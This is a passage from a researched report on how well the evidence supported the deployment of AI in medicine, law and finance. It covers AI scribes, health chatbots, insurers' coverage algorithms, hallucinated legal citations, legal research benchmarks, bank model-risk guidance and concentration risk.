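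Small error rates could still matter at this scale. At a hypothetical rate of one serious, uncaught mistake per 1,000 notes, the Cleveland Clinic's 3.5 million visits would have produced 3,500 notes with such mistakes. Doctors also make mistakes when they write notes, so a useful trial would have independent reviewers count serious errors, including omissions, in both AI-drafted and doctor-written notes, then track patient outcomes. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* (Sossong, Kalaydjian and colleagues, 2026) also reports that reviewers want more evaluation of patient outcomes and note quality, because AI scribes sometimes invent or omit information.

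The case for calling scribes premature is weaker than it is for the sepsis model, because a doctor can correct a draft before it affects anybody and a hospital can switch the tool off fairly easily. But doctors will catch errors only if they keep reading the drafts, and hospitals have a financial incentive to fill the time scribes save with more patients. Rotenstein and colleagues estimate that a scribe brings in an extra $167 a month per clinician from additional visits. Haimovich and Fazel advise against using the saved time this way until someone has studied the effect on workload and safety.

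Money may also explain why scribes attracted so many vendors, more than 100 by an estimate that Merlino and colleagues cite. In a 2026 commentary for the National Academy of Medicine, Hossein Estiri argues that health AI investment has gone disproportionately to administrative efficiency rather than the harder problems of patient outcomes and access. Scribes fit the theory about process measures closely, since hospitals can record minutes saved within weeks and know what a doctor's minute is worth.

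### Health chatbots

People can ask a general chatbot about their symptoms with no doctor, hospital or regulator involved. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. Whether US law regulates a product as a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do, so a company that offers a general assistant and tells users it does not replace a doctor can usually release it without clearance.

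Some of the most quoted evidence in favour of chatbots comes from a study of 195 questions that people had posted on a public internet forum. Haimovich and Fazel report that health professionals preferred the chatbot's answer to a doctor's in 78.6% of evaluations and were far more likely to rate the chatbot as empathetic. But the chatbot's answers were much longer, the raters were not patients, and the study did not track whether the advice helped anyone. It shows that chatbots can write good answers, which is weak evidence for a product that people use to decide whether to go to hospital.

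Bean and colleagues (2025) tested that decision more directly in a randomised experiment, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave 1,298 British volunteers written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some volunteers used one of three language models, and the rest used whatever source they would normally choose, such as a search engine.

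When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Volunteers who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right kind of care in fewer than 44.2%. Neither result was better than the control group's. The volunteers often left out important details and did not always pick the right suggestion from those the model offered.

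The models dated from 2024, and the strongest systems of late 2026 are much more capable. They may be better at asking for missing information, which would address the problem Bean and colleagues found. But better scores on medical exams would not show this, because the older models already answered most questions correctly. The volunteers were acting out invented illnesses, and people in real pain may describe it either more or less carefully.

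Whether chatbots help also depends on what people would do without them. Someone with easy access to a doctor might be worse off relying on a chatbot, while someone who would otherwise have guessed might gain a lot. A trial could measure the effect by offering a chatbot to a random half of a large group and comparing later emergency visits, delayed diagnoses and deaths. Without such evidence, the effect of consumer chatbots on health is largely unknown, though their knowledge is impressive.

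### Insurers' coverage algorithms

Insurers use algorithms to decide which treatments to approve and for how long. In the United States, the dispute over this practice has centred on Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers to cover elderly and disabled people. The payment per member is mostly fixed, so insurers keep more of the money when they pay for less care.

In November 2023 the families of two men who had died sued UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers. Their complaint, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, alleges that the company used a program called nH Predict to cut short payment for care that the men's doctors considered necessary. The program compares a patient with earlier ones to estimate how long they will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth says that it only guides staff and does not make coverage decisions. In February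 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true.

The figures in the complaint do not establish the program's error rate. The complaint puts the rate at 90% because insurers or judges reverse over 90% of the denials that patients appeal, but it also says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 100,000 denials, patients would appeal 200 and win 180. The other 99,800 denials might all be correct or all be wrong, so the true error rate could be anywhere between 0.18% and almost 100%. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high.

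KFF, a health policy research organisation, found in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* that patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of denials and at least partly won 81.7% of the appeals. Insurers therefore reversed at least part of nearly one denial in ten, and this leaves out wrong denials that nobody challenged. The figures cover decisions made with and without AI, so they cannot show whether algorithms made matters better or worse.

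Regulators have mostly responded by requiring a human decision. Since 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to consider each patient's circumstances, and under Medicare's guidance they cannot end coverage on an algorithm's prediction alone. A California law that took effect in January 2025 requires a licensed clinician to make any denial based on medical need. These rules do not require an insurer to show that its algorithm is accurate, and a reviewer who has a minute for each case may approve whatever the program suggests.

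Medicare has also started using such tools itself. In January 2026 it began WISeR, a six-state trial in which technology companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments. A clinician must make any final decision to refuse a request, but the companies earn a share of the spending they prevent. Medicare can reduce their payments for poor performance, which should discourage careless refusals. Even so, an insurer or reviewer can profit from a wrong refusal that nobody appeals, whereas a hospital gains nothing when its software misses a tumour.

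### The four facts for medicine

The market for medical AI is tiny compared with total health care spending. Americans spent about $5.3 trillion on health care in 2024, according to the US government. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with stakes in AI companies, estimated in *2025: The State of AI in Healthcare* that the industry spent about $1.4 billion on AI in 2025, which is less than 0.03% of the 2024 total. About $600 million of that went to AI scribes.

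| Product | Market size | Uptake | Best evidence | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared devices | No reliable total | 1,430 US authorisations by the end of 2025, but little data on use | Controlled trial on the outcome that matters, for very few products | Mostly patients; makers pay for recalls and some lawsuits |
| Note-writing assistants | About $600 million in the US in 2025 | 14% of surveyed British family doctors; 31% of visits in one Spanish network | Controlled trials on process measures | Patients, and doctors who sign wrong notes |
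| Health chatbots | Hard to separate from general subscriptions | Over 230 million people a week on ChatGPT | Controlled trial with invented cases, which found no benefit | Almost entirely users |
| Coverage algorithms | No reliable total | Common among large insurers, but few counts by type of decision | Reversed appeals, which cannot give an error rate | Patients; insurers may gain from errors |

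Only a few medical AI products have reached the highest level of evidence. The Swedish screening trial tested one use of AI in one country's programme, so its results don't show whether patients benefit from consulting a chatbot before deciding whether to see a doctor.

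## What was known about legal AI's errors when lawyers began to use it?

By the summer of 2023, lawyers knew that chatbots could invent court cases, because two New York lawyers had cited invented cases in a court filing. Over the next few months, the main legal publishers released AI research tools and told customers that these tools avoided inventing cases. The first systematic independent test came in the spring of 2024, when dozens of the largest American law firms were already using AI.

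### Invented cases and "hallucination-free" tools

Lawyers argue largely by showing how courts decided similar disputes before, so a made-up decision can mislead a judge about what the law is. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit in a federal court in Manhattan, the plaintiff's lawyers filed a brief (a written argument) citing seven cases that ChatGPT had made up. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, a later ruling on the same kind of misconduct, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) notes that the *Mata* brief listed one of her own colleagues among the judges in a fake case. In June 2023 the trial judge in *Mata* penalised the two lawyers for misconduct. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes him as writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

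Legal publishers had a plausible remedy in retrieval-augmented generation. A program searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to the language model along with the user's question, so the model can work from real cases instead of what it learned in training. LexisNexis launched Lexis+ AI in October 2023. Its main rival, Thomson Reuters, launched an AI research tool on its Westlaw database in November and a narrower one, Ask Practical Law AI, in January 2024. Thomson Reuters had also paid $650 million for Casetext, a company that told customers its AI assistant "does not make up facts".

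*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) found that none of these companies had published clear evidence for such claims, so a firm buying a tool in late 2023 had to rely on the vendor's word. Even so, by January 2024 at least 41 of the 100 largest American firms had begun to use some form of AI, and 35% of a wider sample of 384 firms worked with at least one provider of generative AI. Individual lawyers were slower to adopt it, and only 14% of the 1,200 in a British survey used generative AI every week.

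### The Stanford test

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, wrote 202 legal questions and publicly registered them before testing the tools, so they could not drop questions that the tools answered well. Eighty were general research questions, including some from practice bar exams. Seventy concerned recent changes in the law or differences between courts, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption that a good answer would correct.

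Legally trained graders scored every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it made a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. An answer was incomplete if the tool refused, missed the point or gave no sources. A separate grader checked a sample of 48 answers and agreed with 85% of the original verdicts.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, ignoring incomplete answers |
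|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows that Ask Practical Law AI looked as safe as Lexis+ AI only because it often gave no usable answer. All three tools still did better than GPT-4 without a database. An earlier study found that general-purpose models hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal questions.

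Westlaw's tool also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and an answer failed if it contained even one false statement. If the tool's errors were equally likely in every word, cutting its answers to 219 words would have lowered its error rate from 33% to about 22%. Length therefore probably explains much of the gap between the two tools, but not all of it.

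The vendors' promises were true only in a narrow sense. LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", and its links did lead to real documents. But when Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it returned a real case that another judge had decided. Westlaw's tool produced an answer in which the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision, which no state court can do. The researchers consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer has to open the source and understand it to notice them.

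The researchers chose many of the questions to probe known weaknesses, so these rates don't measure how often the tools erred in ordinary legal work. However, the tools did no better on bar exam questions than on most of the others. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool and granted it only after the first results came out, so an ordinary customer could hardly have learned the error rate before buying.

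### What newer tests show

The tools have changed a lot since then. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article on a legal research site, advises caution in applying the Stanford results to later products, including a new LexisNexis assistant from January 2025 and a new version of Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel from that August.

The most useful newer comparison, *VLAIR*, tested different products. In July 2025 the benchmarking company Vals AI put 200 research questions to three specialist legal tools and ChatGPT. It gave the same questions to practising lawyers, who could use any resource except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT matched the specialist tools' average of 80% on accuracy, but the specialist tools cited better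 sources.

Vals AI gave partial credit and told the products which jurisdiction to search, so the 80% score in its test cannot be compared directly with the 65% that Lexis+ AI scored in the Stanford test. The lawyers may have lost points for writing shorter answers than the reference answers called for. They still beat the AI products on four of the ten types of question, mainly those where the answer depended on context or on weighing the laws of several jurisdictions.

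Vendors could withdraw before publication. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing. Vendors that had signed up when legal research was planned as part of an earlier Vals study dropped out when it became a separate study. If companies withdraw when they expect to do badly, the published scores will make the industry look better than it is. The test therefore shows that good legal AI could match unaided lawyers on research questions by mid-2025, but not whether the most widely sold tools did.

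Every participant struggled with the one question that required comparing the law in all 50 states. Yet *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) quotes Westlaw advertising "comprehensive reports" on such comparisons, and LexisNexis promising to do in minutes what used to take weeks. More than two years after the first launches, vendors were evidently still claiming more than published evidence supported.

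General chatbots have not steadily improved either: *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not consistently fall. GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, invented citations more often than the best model from mid-2024. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.1, and these results may not hold for them.

### Do lawyers work better with AI?

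Several researchers have run controlled trials in law, mostly with students, and the results differ for speed, quality and invented material.

AI makes legal work faster. The first randomised trial, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), gave some law students GPT-4 for realistic legal tasks and found large, consistent time savings. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two later products, OpenAI's o1-preview and Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves real sources. Productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of six tasks. The time saved also depends on how a tool presents its help. In an earlier experiment with 206 students, highlighting the key parts of a legal complaint cut reading time by 30%, while AI summaries saved no time.

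Quality was slower to improve, and GPT-4 raised it only slightly and unevenly. The 127 students in the later trial did substantially better work with AI on four of the six assignments, according to LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025). The two companies supplied their tools free, but law firms and the two universities paid for the research.

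Schwarcz and colleagues report that Vincent AI did not add hallucinations to the students' work. They do not report the same for o1-preview, which worked without a legal database. This fits the Stanford finding that retrieval helps. However, students in a trial may check sources more or less carefully than practising lawyers, who work tired and to deadlines but could lose their licences.

The trial closest to a real legal outcome concerns default judgments, in which a court rules for a creditor because the alleged debtor never responded. Somebody still has to check the creditor's paperwork, and a mistake can leave a person owing a debt that nobody proved. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) randomised reviewers to work with or without an AI assistant, and those who had it were faster and more accurate. The assistant was built for that one task, so the result is better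 evidence for narrow tools with highlights that reviewers can check than for asking a chatbot for legal advice.

Another trial by Schwarcz addresses the worry that AI erodes skill, as the cited study of doctors and tumours suggested. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an interview with him, reports that students who used AI early in a task did better later, even after losing access to it. He also discusses the risks of letting AI revise finished work. None of these trials measured whether clients' cases or contracts turned out better, so legal AI, like AI scribes, has reached the level of controlled trials on process measures.

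### Who files invented citations?

Most of the public evidence about errors in real use comes from a database kept by the French researcher Damien Charlotin. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) puts the total at 2,334 in late November 2026.

Hicks reports that people without lawyers account for most of these cases. An October 2025 analysis by Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted by Willison, found the same for the United States. She blames the cost of lawyers, which leaves people relying on free or cheap AI tools. As of February 2026, the database held 239 American cases in which a lawyer was responsible, according to Elrod.

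Law firms and people without lawyers are different markets. A law firm pays for a research subscription, has access to real case records and employs people trained to read them. Somebody fighting an eviction alone may have only a free chatbot and no way to judge its answer. Magesh and colleagues warn that a model's tendency to accept a user's mistaken assumptions is especially dangerous for these users. The legal tools they tested handled false assumptions fairly well, but most people without lawyers cannot afford those tools.

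New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and 117 had appeared in the fourth by late November. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, but the latest figures are probably incomplete. Vaquill, a legal AI vendor, found 2,184 cases in the database on October 12, and the total grew by 150 in the next six weeks or so. At least 33 of those additions must be older decisions that Charlotin had only just found, since only 117 cases belong to the fourth quarter. The drop of about 19% from the first quarter to the third could shrink as he finds more.

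Reporting also varies by country. About 68% of the cases in October came from the United States, where Charlotin says court information is easier to get. The barrister Matthew Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, had counted 100 suspected or confirmed British cases by then.

Charlotin does not think there are many cases, all things considered, and they are surely a small share of the millions of lawsuits that courts handle each year. But he says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database leaves out other fake citations, including any that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored. His figures therefore give a minimum number of errors but reveal little about the error rate.

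### Why does the lawyer pay instead of the vendor?

American states license lawyers but not the books, databases or software they use, so a company can sell a legal AI tool without first proving that it works. The law relies instead on lawyers to check each document. Professional rules require them to know the risks of their tools, supervise the work they delegate and tell courts the truth. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure makes whoever signs a filing responsible for it.

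*United States v. Farris* (2026), a ruling by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes a brief that contained AI errors. Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer with a clean 40-year record, had a staff member upload court documents to CoCounsel, which drafted a brief arguing for a shorter sentence. Howe worked on the draft for six hours but did not check its citations properly. The cases were real, but three quotations were false. The brief also said that the court had overturned a longer sentence in an earlier case, when the court had upheld it. The judges became suspicious partly because the file was called "CoCounsel Skill Results".

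The court refused to pay Howe for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. His client, who could not afford a lawyer, had to wait while a new lawyer started over. The court ordered nothing against Thomson Reuters, but it told lawyers that the risk remains even when a tool comes from a trusted provider, and cited the Stanford study as evidence.

Tsoy finds that it does not matter whether the provider or its business customers are liable, but this holds only if the customers know roughly how often the product fails. Law firms in 2023 did not know this, and a firm that blames each error on its own lawyer's carelessness has little reason to ask the vendor for a discount.

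Fines alone may not make lawyers check either. Suppose that checking every citation in a brief costs a lawyer $600 of time, that one unchecked brief in ten contains a false citation, and that courts notice half of these. A $2,500 fine, which the lawyer in Elrod's ruling paid, would then cost a lawyer who doesn't check an average of $125 a brief, far less than checking. Checking saves money only when the total penalty exceeds $12,000. Losing a client, a fee and a reputation can easily cost a lawyer that much, but people who represent themselves have no professional reputation to lose.

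Courts have mostly strengthened the lawyer's duty. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring filers to certify that a human had checked any AI-generated text, then decided that existing rules were enough. California and Texas have proposed rules that would require lawyers or other signers to vouch for their citations. All of these rules govern the person who files the document, and none would require a vendor to publish an error rate.

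### Errors that no court sees

A court or an opponent can detect an invented case by looking it up. They have to search a real case's text to catch a false quotation, and read and understand the case to catch a false description. An argument that leaves out the best precedent for the client may look sound to everyone but a specialist.

Elrod observes that AI errors in court are now often false quotations or false statements about real cases. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute in which a lawyer used AI to revise a brief, admitted not verifying its citations, and filed a corrected version. The correction removed the quotation marks from the false quotations but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. Software that only checks that cases exist would have passed both versions. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated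 as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests should check whether a cited authority supports the claim in the right jurisdiction and at the right date. Invented cases could become less common while these subtler errors increase, and Charlotin's database would include only some of the subtler errors.

Errors in legal work are also easiest to find in court filings, because an opponent gains by exposing them. Nobody has that role in private advice. In the Stanford test, Westlaw's tool said that a California court had found a ban on grocery stores in a building potentially unenforceable, when the court had decided the opposite. A lawyer who relied on that answer might tell a client to open a store there, and the client would learn of the mistake only when somebody sued.

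Errors in contracts can go unnoticed for longer than errors in court filings. The other side has no reason to mention a badly drafted clause that favours it, and the clause may not matter until a deal collapses years later. By then, it may be impossible to tell whether a model or an associate wrote it. Nobody keeps a public count of such mistakes, so almost all the publicly known errors are from court, where people were already looking for them.

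### The four facts for law

Use of AI in legal work has risen a great deal since 2024. Hicks cites a 2026 industry report in which most legal professionals used general-purpose AI tools at work, and a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used them, up from 80% a year earlier. Neither figure measures how much of that use shaped advice or filings.

| Product | Market size | Uptake | Best evidence | Who bears the harm |
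|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research tools for lawyers | No reliable total; Thomson Reuters paid $650 million for one maker | No separate count; at least 41 of the 100 largest US firms used some AI by January 2024 | Controlled trials on process measures, mostly with students | Clients, and lawyers who sign the work |
| General chatbots used by lawyers | Hard to separate from general subscriptions | Most legal professionals in a 2026 industry report | Controlled trials on process measures, with older models | Clients, and lawyers who sign the work |
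| Chatbots used by people without lawyers | Small per user, since many use free tools | No reliable count, but most court cases over invented material | Accuracy on test questions, with high error rates in older models | Users, their opponents and the courts |

The legal research tools of late 2023 were deployed prematurely by the definition used here, because large firms adopted them on vendors' claims alone. Lawyers' duty to check the output limited the damage, and the evidence on lawyers' use has since improved. People without lawyers are worse off, because the evidence on their use is the weakest, they have nobody to check the answers, and they often get only one chance to put their case.

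## Do financial rules keep AI waiting for evidence?

Since 2011, US federal supervisors have told banks how to check a statistical model before relying on it, whereas states do not test the software that lawyers buy. Finance is also one of the heaviest users of AI, so it is a good test of whether rules slow deployment.

The rules cover older kinds of AI, such as models that score loan applications, but not the chatbots and agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) that banks have adopted since 2023. Even where the rules apply, they protect the bank better than they protect its customers.

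### How does a bank check a model?

The main American document for fifteen years was SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks. A "model" here is a method that turns data into a numerical estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Under the guidance, a bank should take these steps:

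1. The developers write down what the model is for, explain its design and data, and test it, including with extreme inputs.
2. People who did not build the model, and who gain nothing from its approval, examine it. They look at the theory, the data and how far the output moves when an input changes slightly.
3. If they find significant deficiencies, the bank either does not use the model or uses it only under tight limits until somebody fixes them.
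4. Once the model is in use, staff check that its inputs are still correct, compare it with other models and record how often employees overrule it. Frequent overruling suggests that the model needs rebuilding.
5. The bank compares the model's predictions with what happened.
6. It reviews every model at least once a year and validates any material change.

The fifth step usually includes back-testing, in which the bank tests the model on data from a period that the developers didn't use to build it. Suppose a model gives 5,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default within a year. The bank should expect about 100 defaults, and if borrowers default independently of one another, the number should fall between about 80 and 120 in 19 years out of 20. If 150 default, something is probably wrong with the model. But borrowers don't default independently in a recession, so the bank also has to work out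 whether the model or the economy caused the extra defaults.

On the five-level scale, this amounts to accuracy on past data before use and performance in live use afterwards. Banks do not have to run controlled trials. But a bank that followed SR 11-7 could not have bought a credit model on the vendor's word alone, as law firms did with research tools in 2023, because the guidance applies equally to vendor models.

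Back-testing a lending model can miss applicants it wrongly refused, because a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose a model refuses 300 of 1,000 applicants, and 200 of the 300 would have repaid. The bank has repayment records only for the 700 it accepted, so the back-test can look perfect although two-thirds of the refusals were mistakes. Some lenders partly make up for this with data on how refused applicants later repaid other lenders, but no such data exists for people whom every lender refused.

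The guidance lists financial loss, poor business decisions and damage to the bank's reputation as the consequences of a bad model. All three fall on the bank, so the guidance was never mainly about those people.

### What changed in April 2026?

On April 17, 2026, three federal agencies replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter and looser document, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2).

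| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Validation before first use | Expected, unless missing data or another limitation makes it unfeasible | General practice, but an urgent business need can justify going ahead |
| Review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Who validates | Generally people with no stake in the result | Rigour matters more than how the bank organises the work |
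| Banks covered | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Generative AI and agents | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The agencies also wrote that they will not criticise a bank for departing from the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. On the same day, the OCC withdrew its 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), its bulletin announcing the change.

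A single footnote excludes generative AI because the technology is "novel and rapidly evolving". That reason has some merit, since a vendor may update a language model several times a year, and each update would need a new validation. Back-tests also compare predictions with outcomes, and a paragraph of text often has no outcome to check. SR 11-7 did not clearly cover such tools either, since it applied to models with numerical outputs and asked only for "a rigorous control process" for other tools. But the newest and least tested systems now face the weakest expectations. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers must work out the risks of agents for themselves.

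Regulators have since published two documents to help bank examiners. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, released questions and risk tiers that examiners may use. In November, the OCC (2026) published a framework aimed mostly at generative AI and agents, which it calls "Super Intelligence" to comply with the same executive order that changed the Census question.

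The OCC's framework sensibly judges a system by what it could do if it fails, not by how advanced it is. A simple program that can move money may be more dangerous than a sophisticated one that drafts memos. However, the framework creates no enforceable requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary. Nearly every control the framework lists is something a bank "may" do. The Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat has asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

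It is unclear how much the 2011 guidance slowed banks down. While it was in force, they used thousands of models and began adopting chatbots. The $30 billion threshold offers a better test than any available so far. If the rules did slow adoption, then after April 2026 banks just below the threshold should have started adopting new credit models faster than banks just above it.

### What must a lender tell someone it refuses?

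American borrowers have a separate protection under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation. A lender generally has 30 days to notify an applicant of a refusal, and it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender can't simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, and the law makes no exception for models that are hard to explain.

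A lender using a traditional scorecard can easily explain a refusal. If an applicant lost 45 points for existing debts and 30 for a short credit history, those are the reasons. Machine learning makes this harder because factors can matter in combination. Suppose a model rejects anyone who has both an irregular income and less than two years of credit history. Changing either fact would have led to approval, so either could be the main reason. The standard methods for explaining complex models assign importance to the factors in different ways, so two methods can give different reasons for the same refusal.

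Giving reasons helps people catch wrong data, such as a debt that belongs to someone else. It helps much less against a biased model, because an applicant who learns that her college counted against her can't see how the model treated everyone else.

In July 2025 the attorney general of Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company. She alleged that the company's underwriting had used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which worked against Black and Hispanic applicants. She also alleged that the company had not tested its models for such effects and had given some people inaccurate reasons for refusing them loans. Because the company settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

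Even an accurate model may raise fairness concerns. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compares traditional models of default with machine learning, using American mortgage data. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch, and in a simulated market the newer models widened the differences in interest rates between groups. Most of this came from the models' greater flexibility in fitting the data, and much less from inferring borrowers' race indirectly. A bank could therefore follow every step of SR 11-7 and still use a model that leaves some groups worse off.

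### Which uses have spread furthest?

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, survey firms about their use of AI. Their *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75% of firms used AI, up from 58% in 2022. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times story, reports that 80% of firms in the regulators' newer survey had deployed AI agents but only 2% gave them much autonomy. About 100 firms completed the newer survey, so 2% is roughly two firms.

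PYMNTS's *Financial Firms Put AI to Work Across 27 Tasks, Study Finds* (2026) has more recent but weaker figures for individual tasks, from a March survey of 60 technology executives at large American companies in several sectors. Every percentage it gives for finance is a multiple of five, which suggests the survey included about 20 financial firms. With that sample size, a figure of 60% has a margin of error of about 21 points.

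**Back-office work** comes first in that survey, with 65% of respondents using AI to decide when to record revenue. Mistakes mostly cost the firm money, and accountants find many of them when the books don't balance. Firms usually rely on their own measurements as evidence and rarely publish them.

About a third of British firms used AI to detect fraud in 2024. Banks can quickly measure how well these systems work in live use because customers complain about payments they didn't make. Avoiding false alarms is harder. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a system catches 90% of the frauds but also flags 1% of genuine payments. In a million payments, it would catch 900 frauds and flag 9,990 genuine payments, or about 11 for each fraud caught. Wrongly flagged customers bear the inconvenience of a blocked card, which the bank's savings don't reflect.

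Surveys differ widely on how many firms use AI in credit decisions. In the American survey, 60% of respondents used it to assess credit risk. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, put the British figure at 16% in October 2024, with another 19% of firms planning to use it within three years. Size and date explain some of the gap, and firms may also differ over whether an old scoring model counts as AI.

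**Trading** looks much more cautious. Breeden's figure for algorithmic trading in 2024 was 11%, and fewer than one in ten firms in the latest British survey expected to let agents execute trades within a year. According to the same Chinese report, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater all forbid AI to make trading decisions by itself.

PYMNTS suggests that AI has spread fastest where rules are clear and firms can check the results. If so, rules may speed up adoption as well as slow it, because they define how much testing is enough. In regulators' meetings described in Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), British bankers and insurers broadly supported the existing approach and saw no immediate need for AI-specific rules.

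Financial firms' caution about using AI for trading probably comes more from self-interest than from rules, since a bad trade can cost a firm a fortune in an afternoon.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares in 2012. On August 1 it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of ordinary, non-AI software. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, reconstructed the events in a 2013 order.

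Knight had written new code to take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme that started that morning. The code reused a switch that had once turned on an old function called Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the firm's eight servers, and nobody checked. When customers' orders arrived, the eighth server ran Power Peg, which no longer counted the shares it had already bought or sold and so kept sending orders.

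While trying to fill 212 small orders, the firm made more than four million trades in 154 stocks. It bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have. Staff trying to fix the problem made it worse by removing the new code from the seven working servers. Internal emails had flagged an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

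Investors rescued Knight within days by investing $400 million in exchange for most of the company, and a rival merged with it the next year. The SEC fined it $12 million, about a fortieth of what it had already lost.

Nearly all the damage was private in the sense used earlier. The harm to society may even have been smaller than the harm to Knight, because much of the money went to other traders who sold to it at high prices and bought from it at low ones. Knight had every reason to be careful, but it wasn't. It was already subject to an SEC rule requiring automatic limits on orders, and the SEC found that its controls fell short. Private damage makes firms want to avoid accidents, but it doesn't make them competent to do so. It did end the problem quickly, since no firm can overlook a loss of $10 million a minute.

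A lender that wrongly refuses thousands of good borrowers gets no such signal, so the error could go on for years. The lender loses a little profit on each borrower and never sees the loss, while each borrower may lose a home or pay far more elsewhere.

### What if every firm uses the same model?

Some harm falls on the financial system as a whole rather than on a particular firm or its customers. Suppose ten banks each use a risk model with a 5% chance of failing badly in a given year. If the models are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is about one in ten trillion. If all ten banks use the same model, it is 5%. The expected number of failures is 0.5 a year in both cases, and each bank's own risk is the same, so no bank would pay extra for a different model. But a financial system can absorb one failing bank much more easily than ten at once.

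Model validation doesn't solve this. Under both versions of the American guidance, a bank should consider assumptions that its own models share, but ten banks can each validate the same product correctly and all approve it.

There are signs that firms already rely on the same suppliers. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) describes a survey in which three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. Only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of the outside systems they used, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances. Such assurances are the lowest level of evidence on the scale, and firms rely on them for systems they consider important.

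In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators for the G20 countries, listed dependence on a few suppliers and similar behaviour across markets among the main risks of AI. A year later it reported that many authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring these risks. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, also governor of the Bank of England, told the G20 in August 2026 that the risks of the most advanced AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*).

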